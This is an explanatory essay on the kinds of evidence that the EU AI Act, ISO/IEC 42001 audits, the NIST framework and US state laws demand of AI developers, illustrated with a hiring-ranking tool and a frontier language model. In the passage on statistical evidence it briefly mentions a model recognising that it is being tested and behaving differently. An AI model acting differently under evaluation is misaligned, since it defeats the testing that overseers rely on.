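# What Evidence AI Laws and Standards Require of Developers

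## Claims, kinds of evidence, and the rules that ask for them

Laws, technical standards and company policies on AI mostly work by requiring the developer, meaning whoever builds a system and is responsible for it, to show something about that system. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers, which it calls "providers", to test and document systems for certain sensitive uses before selling them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, describes how a company should manage its AI work. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. The companies that train the most capable models have also published promises about which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them.

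These laws and standards all call for evidence, but they differ in what counts as evidence. Meeting minutes can satisfy one rule and be useless under another that requires the developer to report a measured error rate. So two companies can both truthfully say that their systems comply after showing quite different things about them.

### The four parts of an evidence rule

Every evidence rule has four parts: a property the developer claims for the system, the material the developer offers in support, a person or body that judges the material, and a consequence if the material is inadequate. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, similarly proposes that engineers who use AI in safety-critical work write down, for each piece of work, the requirement, how they will check it, the rule for accepting the result, and what they will do if the evidence is insufficient.

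In Tan's own trial, an AI system wrote a design program for part of an aircraft wing, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. The stresses that engineering software calculated for the part also looked good. But the plan had required, in advance, evidence that those figures did not depend on how finely the software divided up the structure, and for some criteria that evidence was too weak. Without this requirement, somebody would probably have accepted the figures. Instead, they did not count as a pass, and the question went to engineering judgement.

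Two products can illustrate the parts. One is a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer feeds in 400 applications, the tool scores each one, and recruiters read the top 40. The other is a frontier language model, a general-purpose system among the most capable of its day, which people use for writing, programming and long tasks on a computer.

Once the EU Act's high-risk rules apply to the hiring tool, its developer will have to claim that the tool meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The evidence is mostly a technical file, and the developer itself judges whether that file supports the claim. If the file falls short, the developer cannot lawfully sell the tool, and national authorities can order changes.

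A frontier framework is a company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Under such a framework, the language model's developer might claim that the model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. The evidence consists of test results and expert opinions. The company's own executives judge it, and the policy sets the consequences.

### Five kinds of evidence

A developer's evidence can be a proof, a test result, a record of steps taken, a structured argument, or data from actual use. Tan argues that proofs, statistical tests and human judgement carry different kinds of guarantee and should not be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. That seems right, because a proof usually covers a narrower claim than a test does.

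A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Suppose the hiring tool computes a score f(x, s), where s is the applicant's sex and x is everything else in the application. If the code never reads s, the developer can prove that f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x and every pair of values s and s′. Testing can't give that much certainty. But the tool can still mark applicants down for a degree from a women's college or a gap for maternity leave, because x may include those.

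For the language model, a developer might prove that the software around it never sends a payment without a person's approval, whatever text the model produces. Proving anything about the model's own behavior is much harder, partly because few claims about it are exact enough to prove. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers do not write these models line by line to a full specification. They train the models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what the models can do.

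Statistical evidence consists of test results on a sample, from which the developer estimates or bounds how often the system fails. The hiring tool's developer might run it on 5,000 old applications and find that it shortlists 12% of the men and 9% of the women. The model's developer might send 1,000 requests for dangerous help and count nine harmful answers. Such figures depend on how the developer drew the sample, and they hold only for the version tested; Tan attaches both conditions to statistical guarantees in general. Results on applications for office jobs in 2019, for example, may not predict results on applications for nursing jobs now. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently, in which case the 1,000 answers would not show how it ordinarily behaves.

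Process evidence consists of records showing that people took the prescribed steps, regardless of how the system then behaves. For the hiring tool, it could be a signed review of the training data and a list of the risks that staff considered. For the language model, it could be minutes showing that a safety committee met before release, and a log of the three weeks an outside team spent attacking the model. A bad system can have flawless records, but they are still useful because a developer who never looked at its training data has little reason to believe anything about that data.

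A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Lee and colleagues describe its usual form as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The hiring tool's developer might claim that the tool is acceptably fair for shortlisting office staff at one employer, then divide this into smaller claims about the data, the error rates for different groups and the recruiters' power to overrule the ranking. The language model's developer might claim that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. That developer would need evidence that testers tried and failed to make the model do so, and an argument that they tried hard enough.

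A safety case is therefore built largely from other kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues list seven families that can go into one, including test data, formal methods, expert judgement and data from the field. The developer adds the reasoning, set out so that a critic can challenge a particular step. Change is the weak point, because classical safety cases rely on a stable design with known ways of failing. A supplier may update a language model without telling the companies that build on it, and the update could remove the basis of the safety case for a product such as a hiring tool.

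The last kind of evidence is an operating record, which consists of the logs, incident reports and monitoring data that a developer gathers once the system is in use. For the hiring tool, that means past rankings, complaints, and how well the people hired performed. For the language model, it means reports of misuse and conversations that automatic monitors flagged. An operating record is valuable because it comes from real use, but it becomes available only after any harm has occurred, and it has gaps that more data will not fill. For example, the employer learns how some of the top 40 applicants perform in the job, but not how the other 360 would have performed.

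### Satisfying a rule and establishing a claim

A developer satisfies a rule when it produces the required material and the judge accepts it, but the claim is true only if the system has the claimed property. Either can happen without the other, and the EU's legislators plainly expected that. The European Commission's *Article 82* page gives the provision for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The national authority must then require the company responsible to remove the risk. This provision would be unnecessary if compliance established safety. Conversely, a developer with an excellent hiring tool but no technical file breaks the law even though the product is harmless.

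Part of the gap comes from translating what people want into a written specification. Tan notes that a checking program can be entirely reliable about the specification even when the specification misses part of what people wanted. Similarly, the proof about f(x, s) is valid, but the tool may still be unfair. In regulation, part of a public aim, such as fair hiring, can be lost when legislators turn it into legal requirements, and again when standards committees turn those requirements into technical clauses.

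Under EU law, a developer that meets a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats its system as meeting the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. The presumption does not affect how likely the system is to be safe. It applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements, according to the text of *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

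Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", and that a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. In practice, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it, so it is unlikely to cite such a text. But the review compares the standard with the Act. Whether systems that meet the standard are safe is a separate, empirical question.

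### Self-declaration and outside assessment

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The EU Act has two versions for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the first, in which the developer verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. The second, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, requires a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out such assessments. The notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards.

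The type of assessment depends on what the system is used for. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III all follow internal control, with no notified body. Recruitment tools come under point 4, so the hiring tool can reach the market on its developer's own declaration. Developers of biometric systems, in point 1, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's substitute specifications. The Commission can extend outside assessment to systems in points 2 to 8, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

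A frontier language model on its own goes through neither procedure, because the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and has the Commission supervise them. Under a voluntary company policy, the company judges its own evidence unless it asks someone else to.

Outside assessment helps because people judge their own files too leniently, but it does not change the kind of evidence in those files. A notified body that reads a record of a data review is still looking at process evidence, and a careful in-house experiment may establish more about the system than that reading does.

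### Degrees of legal force

A statute binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the presumption of conformity gives developers a reason to follow them. So far the AI Act has one, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. The rest were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. A developer that follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption about accuracy or human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk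 rules.

If a standard is certifiable, an auditor can issue a certificate to an organization that meets it. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main example in AI. Customers may care about the certificate, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management system the Act requires, so it commissioned a new standard.

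Voluntary frameworks carry even less force. NIST describes its own framework as voluntary and "non-sector specific". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, though a developer may rely on it to show compliance. The EU regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and does not give them the presumption of conformity. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what evidence it called for.

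Unless a law makes a company's commitment a duty, only the risk to its reputation holds the company to it. Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that leading technology executives signed one such commitment in September, a framework for regulating themselves.

Guidance to inspectors does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the White House ordered federal agencies on 29 September to change the term, and that legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

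The table covers EU, US federal and international instruments. Narrower rules also exist, such as New York City's law on hiring tools and China's standard for generative AI.

| Instrument | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Statute | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Statute | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
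| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Statute | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Harmonised standard | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Other standards for the AI Act | Harmonised standards once cited | In development as of October |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary code, no presumption | Endorsed by the Commission |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Published in 2023 |
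| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | Version 1.0, under revision |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary framework | Final since August; unpublished as of September |
| OCC framework for bank examiners | Supervisory guidance | Issued in 2026 |
| Technology executives' self-regulation framework | Company commitment | Signed in September 2026 |
| Frontier frameworks | Company commitment | Each company sets its own |

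## Evidence about how a company works: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are about the organization that builds or uses AI, and only indirectly about any particular system. Most of the evidence they call for is therefore evidence of process, such as policies, assessments, approvals and minutes. Independent certifiers audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue certificates. NIST doesn't run a certification scheme, so a company that says it follows the framework has usually assessed itself.

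### The documents behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, defines a management system as the connected parts of an organization that set policies and objectives, and the processes for reaching them. Any organization can have one, even a sole trader. The hiring tool scores 400 applications so that recruiters can read the top 40. Suppose its developer wants a certificate.

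The company first writes down the scope, meaning which of its activities the management system covers. The scope may include only one department, in which case "organization" in the standard means that department alone. Top management then issues an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The policy can be a page or two long and need not mention how well the tool ranks people.

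The company next writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Staff then list what could go wrong and estimate how bad each outcome would be for the company, for individuals and for society. They also estimate how likely each outcome is, where they can, and compare the results with the criteria. The method has to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, so staff can't just improvise a new list each year.

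BIS's *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), the identical edition from India's national standards body, sets out a separate impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 that focuses on people outside the company. The company assesses how the tool's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies in the setting where employers will use it. For the hiring tool, an honest assessment would include good applicants whose applications no recruiter reads. The company must record the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but it decides which outsiders may see the result.

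The company then chooses its controls, or measures for limiting risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them, on subjects from data records to a channel for staff to report concerns. The company compares its choices with that list and writes a statement of applicability, which names the controls the company needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can leave out controls from the annex and add its own. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

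These controls include testing. Under A.6.2.4, the company documents how it will verify and validate the system and the criteria it will use. Under A.6.2.5, it makes sure that the system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, and no maximum gap between groups of applicants. The only other document it makes binding is a vocabulary of AI terms. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* describes a separate ISO specification that covers dataset checks, model performance and robustness, but a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using it.

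The remaining documents show that the management system is running. The company decides what to monitor and how, and it keeps the results. It audits itself at planned intervals. Top management reviews the audits, the monitoring results and any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. The company has to correct each nonconformity, look for the cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and see whether the fix worked.

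### How certifiers check them

A certification body is the outside organization that audits the company and grants the certificate. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for these bodies to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying any kind of management system. NABCB, the Indian accreditation board that checks certification bodies, sets out clauses from both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

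The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors obtain the documents, learn how the company designed its management system, and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. At the hiring company, they would read the scope, the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. In stage 2, according to NABCB, they evaluate how effectively the company has implemented the system and confirm that it follows "its own policies, objectives and procedures".

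The rules name three audit methods, which are interviewing staff, watching them work and reading records. Running the AI system is not among the three, though the rules allow other methods. Auditors see only a sample, which they must tell the client at the closing meeting, and the written report must include a disclaimer about it.

Suppose the hiring company has 12 AI products and the auditors read the files on four of them at each yearly visit. If they chose at random each time, they would have a two in three chance of missing the hiring tool on the first visit, and about a 30% chance, (2/3)³, of missing it on all of the first three. Auditors are supposed to select evidence by risk, which should make a hiring tool a likely choice. But they learn about the risks partly from the company's own risk assessment, so a company that underrates a product's risk may also steer the auditors away from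 it.

Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. Before that decision, the company must correct any major nonconformity the auditors found, and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Certificates normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they do cover complaints, changes and progress on earlier nonconformities. The certifier can also audit the company at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

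ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) deals mostly with the qualifications of these auditors. Each needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that allowed it. One year of AI experience seems little preparation for judging whether a company has validated a ranking model properly, although a team can bring in technical experts. For up to two years after the year of publication, a lead auditor can substitute three information-security audits for the three AI audits otherwise required.

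The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its client on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name, and it may not outsource the certification audit. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If it can't audit adequately without that material, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access.

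The certificate must state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. NABCB also reproduces the general rule that a company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, and a note that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". So the certification rules forbid a seller from advertising a "42001-certified hiring tool". A company that wants a mark on its product needs a separate product certification scheme, which can take the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account.

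In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved ISO's *Information technology* (2023) as a European standard without changes, so it is now also EN ISO/IEC 42001. The "EN" may also confuse European buyers, because following the standard still gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission requested a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, for the Act.

### A valid certificate and a poor ranking

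Suppose the hiring company defines success as agreement with human recruiters. It plans to test the tool on 400 old applications, from which recruiters shortlisted 40 people. Its written target is for the tool's top 40 to include at least 28 of those people (70%). In validation, the top 40 includes 30 of them (75%). Staff document the test, managers accept the residual risk, and the company puts the tool on sale.

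But the recruiters had favoured applicants from a few well-known employers, and having worked for one is a weak sign of who does the job well. A good work-sample test of all 400 applicants would have shown that only nine of the best 40 were in the tool's top 40. A random draw of 40 would include four of them on average, so the tool does somewhat better than chance, but the recruiters don't see 31 of the 40 strongest applicants.

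Whether an audit exposes a poor ranking depends on how the company came to sell it. The table includes this example in its fourth row, along with some easier cases.

| What happened | Clause or control an auditor could cite | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The company never tested the ranking | A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Nonconformity |
| It missed its own target and sold the tool anyway | A.6.2.5, deployment | Nonconformity |
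| Its impact assessment ignored wrongly rejected applicants | 6.1.4, impact assessment | Nonconformity, if the auditor notices |
| It met its target, but the target measured the wrong thing | 9.1, monitoring and measurement | Probably a certificate |
| An update made the ranking worse | 8.2, repeated risk assessment; A.6.2.6, monitoring | Depends on what the company monitors |

Clause 9.1 gives the auditor the strongest basis for questioning the company's choice of measure. It requires the company to determine methods that "ensure valid results", so an auditor who knew something about hiring research could ask why agreement with past recruiters is a valid measure of a good ranking. But the same clause lets the company determine what to measure, and auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and to objective evidence. If the company has explained, approved and documented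 its choice, many auditors would find no nonconformity to record.

Clause 10.2 requires the company to correct nonconformities, but this does not help much either. ISO defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, so a bad ranking counts as one only if a requirement specifies how good the ranking must be. ISO/IEC 42006 does direct auditors to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its management system, but here the company met its objective of 70% by reaching 75%.

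The same audit would have exposed the problem if the company had promised that the top 40 would contain at least 20 of the 40 best performers on a work-sample test. Its own records would have shown nine, a clear failure that both its staff and its auditors could see. The certificate is only as informative as the criteria the company writes for itself, so a buyer who wants to know about the ranking should ask for those criteria and the latest results. A sensible first request is the version of the statement of applicability cited on the certificate.

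### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. In a comparison with another ISO standard, it describes Govern as a culture of risk management that is "cultivated and present", and Map as recognizing the context and identifying its risks. Under Measure, the organization assesses and tracks those risks. Under Manage, it ranks them and decides how to respond, possibly by not releasing the system.

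Under Govern, the hiring company would decide who can stop a release. Under Map, it would record that recruiters read only the top 40 applications, so a scoring error that moves someone from 35th place to 45th removes that person from consideration, while an error that moves someone from 300th to 310th has no effect. Under Measure, it would test how often errors push applicants out of the top 40. Under Manage, an executive would decide whether that rate was tolerable or whether recruiters should read 80 applications instead.

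Each function is divided into outcomes, which are short statements of what should be true once an organization has done the work. In NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify*, the broad outcomes for the Measure function are that the organization applies appropriate methods and metrics, evaluates its systems for "trustworthy characteristics", and has ways to track identified risks over time. The framework itself gives more detailed outcomes. Under Measure 2.5, the system is "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", and the organization documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. Under Measure 2.6, the system is "demonstrated to be safe" and "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance".

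These outcomes concern the product more directly than most of ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the organization has to show that the system itself is valid and safe. But the framework leaves the risk tolerance to the organization and any legal or industry limits that apply. A developer that tolerates one serious error in a hundred uses and another that tolerates one in a million can both achieve Measure 2.6. The hiring company could offer its 75% agreement with recruiters to demonstrate validity.

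Still, a company that took Measure seriously would have to record some useful facts about the limits of its testing, such as that it tested the tool only on office jobs. Under Measure 1.1, organizations also document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. The hiring company would have to write that nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, and an outsider would learn more about the tool from that than from the 75% figure.

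Because the framework is voluntary, nobody outside the company judges this material unless a customer, regulator or court decides to. Companies can reuse their paperwork, because NIST publishes tables that match its outcomes to other documents. One table pairs Govern 4.3, which covers practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information, with the guidance on verification and validation in ISO/IEC 42001. A match means only that the two documents cover the same subject, so evidence that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

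### The Generative AI Profile, the revision and the benchmark guidance

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and similar content. The Profile aims to help organizations with risks that are "unique to or augmented by" generative AI (NIST, 2025). It describes 12 of these risks, including confident false statements and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests actions under each of the four functions. The developer of a frontier language model could use it as a checklist of things to test, but it doesn't set a rate of false statements or harmful answers at which the developer must hold the model back.

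NIST says that it is revising the main framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This would presumably affect the heading Govern 3, which refers to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The deletions would change which risks the framework mentions but would not add a pass mark.

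NIST's newer work on evaluation covers measurement in more detail. In July 2025 it published an outline for a future standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Early in 2026 it followed with a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, NIST AI 800-2. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of the evaluation, run the test, and analyze and report the results. A developer that followed it would have to explain what its score is supposed to measure, which the hiring company did not do.

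NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark is meant to represent. Developers often report the two as a single quantity. If pᵢ is the probability that the model answers question i correctly, its accuracy on a benchmark of n questions is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. Its expected accuracy on the wider population is the average of p over all the questions that could have been in the benchmark.

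Suppose a model is tested on 200 questions and always gets the same 160 right and the other 40 wrong. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%, and repeating the test adds no information. Its accuracy on questions of that kind in general is still uncertain, because it might have scored higher or lower on a different 200, and only testing it on more questions can reduce that uncertainty. If a developer repeats the test ten times and reports almost no uncertainty, the report is accurate only for those 200 questions and may be quite wrong about how the model performs for its users. Even an estimate of the model's general accuracy assumes that the benchmark resembles real use, which the statistics cannot establish.

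### Legal credit in Texas and Colorado

A voluntary document can gain legal effect when a statute gives companies a legal benefit for following it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognized AI risk management framework also qualifies, and ISO/IEC 42001 seems a natural candidate. A company that discovers its violation through testing, including adversarial testing, has the same defence without having to follow any framework.

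As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI act gave a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the NIST framework, with ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The legislature later postponed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026 while debate over its contents continued, so the defence may not survive in its original form.

It is unclear what would count as complying with the NIST documents in court. The Profile offers suggestions, and no organization has to adopt them all. A company could show that it considered each one and had reasons for those it skipped, but its opponent could reply that it skipped the ones that mattered. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be clearer evidence, since an outsider issued it against a list of requirements. But neither a certificate nor extensive documentation shows that the system did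 not discriminate. The Texas defence benefits a company that looked for its own violations and found one. Because Texas law refers to the most recent version of the Profile, a revision by NIST would change the terms of the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature.

### How much a process audit can support

An obvious objection to process audits is that they mostly examine what the company did, while people care about what the AI system does. The hiring example shows that a company can follow its process honestly and still produce a system that behaves badly. In the standard, ISO partly concedes this by noting that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A certificate may even do harm if buyers take it as a reason to skip their own tests.

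The best reply is that AI systems change after launch. Suppose the hiring company updates its model every month. A test before launch covers one version, and by the end of the year customers are using the twelfth. ISO cites continuous learning, in which a system's behavior changes during use, as a reason AI needs special management. A company with a working management system reassesses the risks when it plans a significant change, keeps logs, and has a named person who must act when something goes wrong. If it discovers in October that the June update gave lower scores to applicants with career gaps, it can find out which employers used that version, re-rank those applicants and tell the employers, which it could not do without records, even if its launch test had been excellent.

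I find this reply convincing for failures that somebody notices, because a crash, a run of complaints or a sudden drop in a monitored figure gives the company something to trace. The company has no such lead on the 31 strong applicants whom the tool hid from recruiters, since they don't know how the tool scored them and the employer never learns what it missed. The same is true when a language model gives subtly bad advice to people who can't recognize that it's bad. Good records help with these failures only after someone has run a test that looks for them, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of that test to the company.

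## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: a technical file and thresholds the developer sets

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide what to test and how well the system must perform. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are stricter. They require a developer to test the system against thresholds written down beforehand, before selling it, and to keep a technical file with records ranging from the origin of the training data to signed test reports. But the developer still chooses the thresholds, and in most cases nobody outside the company reads the file before the product goes on sale.

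The rules cover two groups of systems. The first, which includes the hiring tool, consists of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. The second consists mainly of AI used as a safety component in products, such as lifts or medical devices, that already require outside assessment under EU product law.

### The new dates

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules.

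Sources give different dates for the regulation's adoption. The European Parliament's research service says that Parliament and the Council adopted it on 29 May 2026. The legislative text from the Council of the European Union (2026) gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision. The version in the Official Journal is dated 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

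The postponement has a lasting effect because systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. So if the hiring company sells its tool to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to others without a technical file. A company that updates its model every month would have to decide whether any of those updates is a significant change, and the recitals give no test for that.

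### Article 9: risks, thresholds and an unnamed judge

The evidence starts with a risk management system, which the developer must run throughout the product's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page has the current text, which the 2026 amendments did not change. The developer first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates those risks, including under foreseeable misuse, and later adds any revealed by data from actual use. Finally, it adopts measures to address them.

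One risk of the hiring tool is that good applicants with career gaps rarely reach the top 40. A foreseeable misuse is that an employer uses it to rank its own staff for redundancy. If employers use the tool to choose apprentices, the developer also has to consider its effect on people under 18.

Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a prejudiced recruiter reads the top 40 applications and throws out those with foreign names, the developer need not count that harm, because it can do little about it.

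The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it can't eliminate and give customers the information they need, with training where appropriate. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

The Act doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. For the hiring tool, the developer does, since no one else has to approve the product before sale. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for hiring or any other use.

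Article 9(8) requires the developer to test the system before it goes on sale, and earlier in development as appropriate, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the developer measures, and a threshold is the value at which the result becomes a failure. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but it presumably means that the threshold concerns how often something happens, or how confident the developer can be about that rate, because testing a ranking model on a sample of applications cannot show that it never goes wrong.

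Suppose the developer runs the hiring tool on 5,000 old applications, half of them from men and half from women, and it shortlists 12% of the men and 9% of the women. Whether it passes depends on what the developer wrote down beforehand:

- If the metric is the difference between the two rates and the limit is five percentage points, the tool passes, with a gap of three.
- If the metric is the ratio of the two rates and the minimum is 0.8, the tool fails, because 9/12 is 0.75.
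- If the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap has to stay below five points, the tool passes, because the interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.7.

The tool would fail the last of these criteria if the same two rates came from a test of 400 applications, because the confidence interval would reach nine points. Article 9(8) does not set the metric, the limit, the confidence level or the number of applications. The developer has to be able to defend its choices as appropriate to the tool's purpose, and it could make a case for each of the three criteria.

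The words "prior defined" also give less protection than they seem to. They stop a developer from setting a threshold to fit the final results, but developers test their models constantly while building them. A team that has seen a gap of about three points in every trial knows that a limit of five is safe, and it can write that limit into the plan before the official test. The team then complies with the wording but has little chance of failing the test.

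### Data, the technical file and logs

Article 10 requires the developer of a system that learns from data to use training, validation and testing sets that are relevant and sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also examine these sets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or otherwise harm people's rights, take appropriate measures against any it finds, and state its assumptions about what the data measure.

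That last duty is useful to the hiring company, whose recruiters had favoured applicants from a few well-known employers. If the company trains and tests its tool on their past decisions, it has to write down its assumption that a recruiter's shortlist shows which applicants are good, and someone on the team may then question it. The company doesn't have to test the assumption, for example against work samples, unless the Act's duties on bias and representativeness require that in its case.

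Checking for bias often requires data that applicants don't supply. An application may reveal a person's sex but seldom their ethnicity or disability, and EU data protection law ordinarily forbids companies from processing data about either. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to AI systems and models outside the high-risk group.

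The developer may use sensitive data only if it can show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias. It must record why it needed the sensitive data, must not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Even with these conditions, a hiring company can't simply cite the law as its reason for never having compared its shortlisting rates for different ethnic groups.

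Article 11 requires the technical file, which the developer completes before sale and then keeps up to date. The file has to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies", in the words of the amended text, and to give authorities and notified bodies what they need to check this. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the intended purpose, the design choices and the reasons for them
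- where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the testing procedures and metrics, with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom customers will use the system
- an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system
- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the product after sale.

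Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones that the law calls small mid-caps, may supply these elements on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

The hiring company measured its tool's agreement with past recruiters, and the tool missed most of the best applicants. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would probably not have caught the weakness in this measure. Annex IV addresses it by requiring the company to explain in writing why agreement with recruiters is a suitable measure.

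Agreement with the recruiters is a sensible metric if the system's intended purpose is to imitate them at lower cost, but a poor one if the purpose is to find the people who will do the job best. The developer defines the purpose, but under the Act, that definition includes what the developer writes in its instructions and sales material as well as in the technical file. A company that advertises "the best candidates" therefore can't easily claim in its file that the system is only meant to imitate recruiters.

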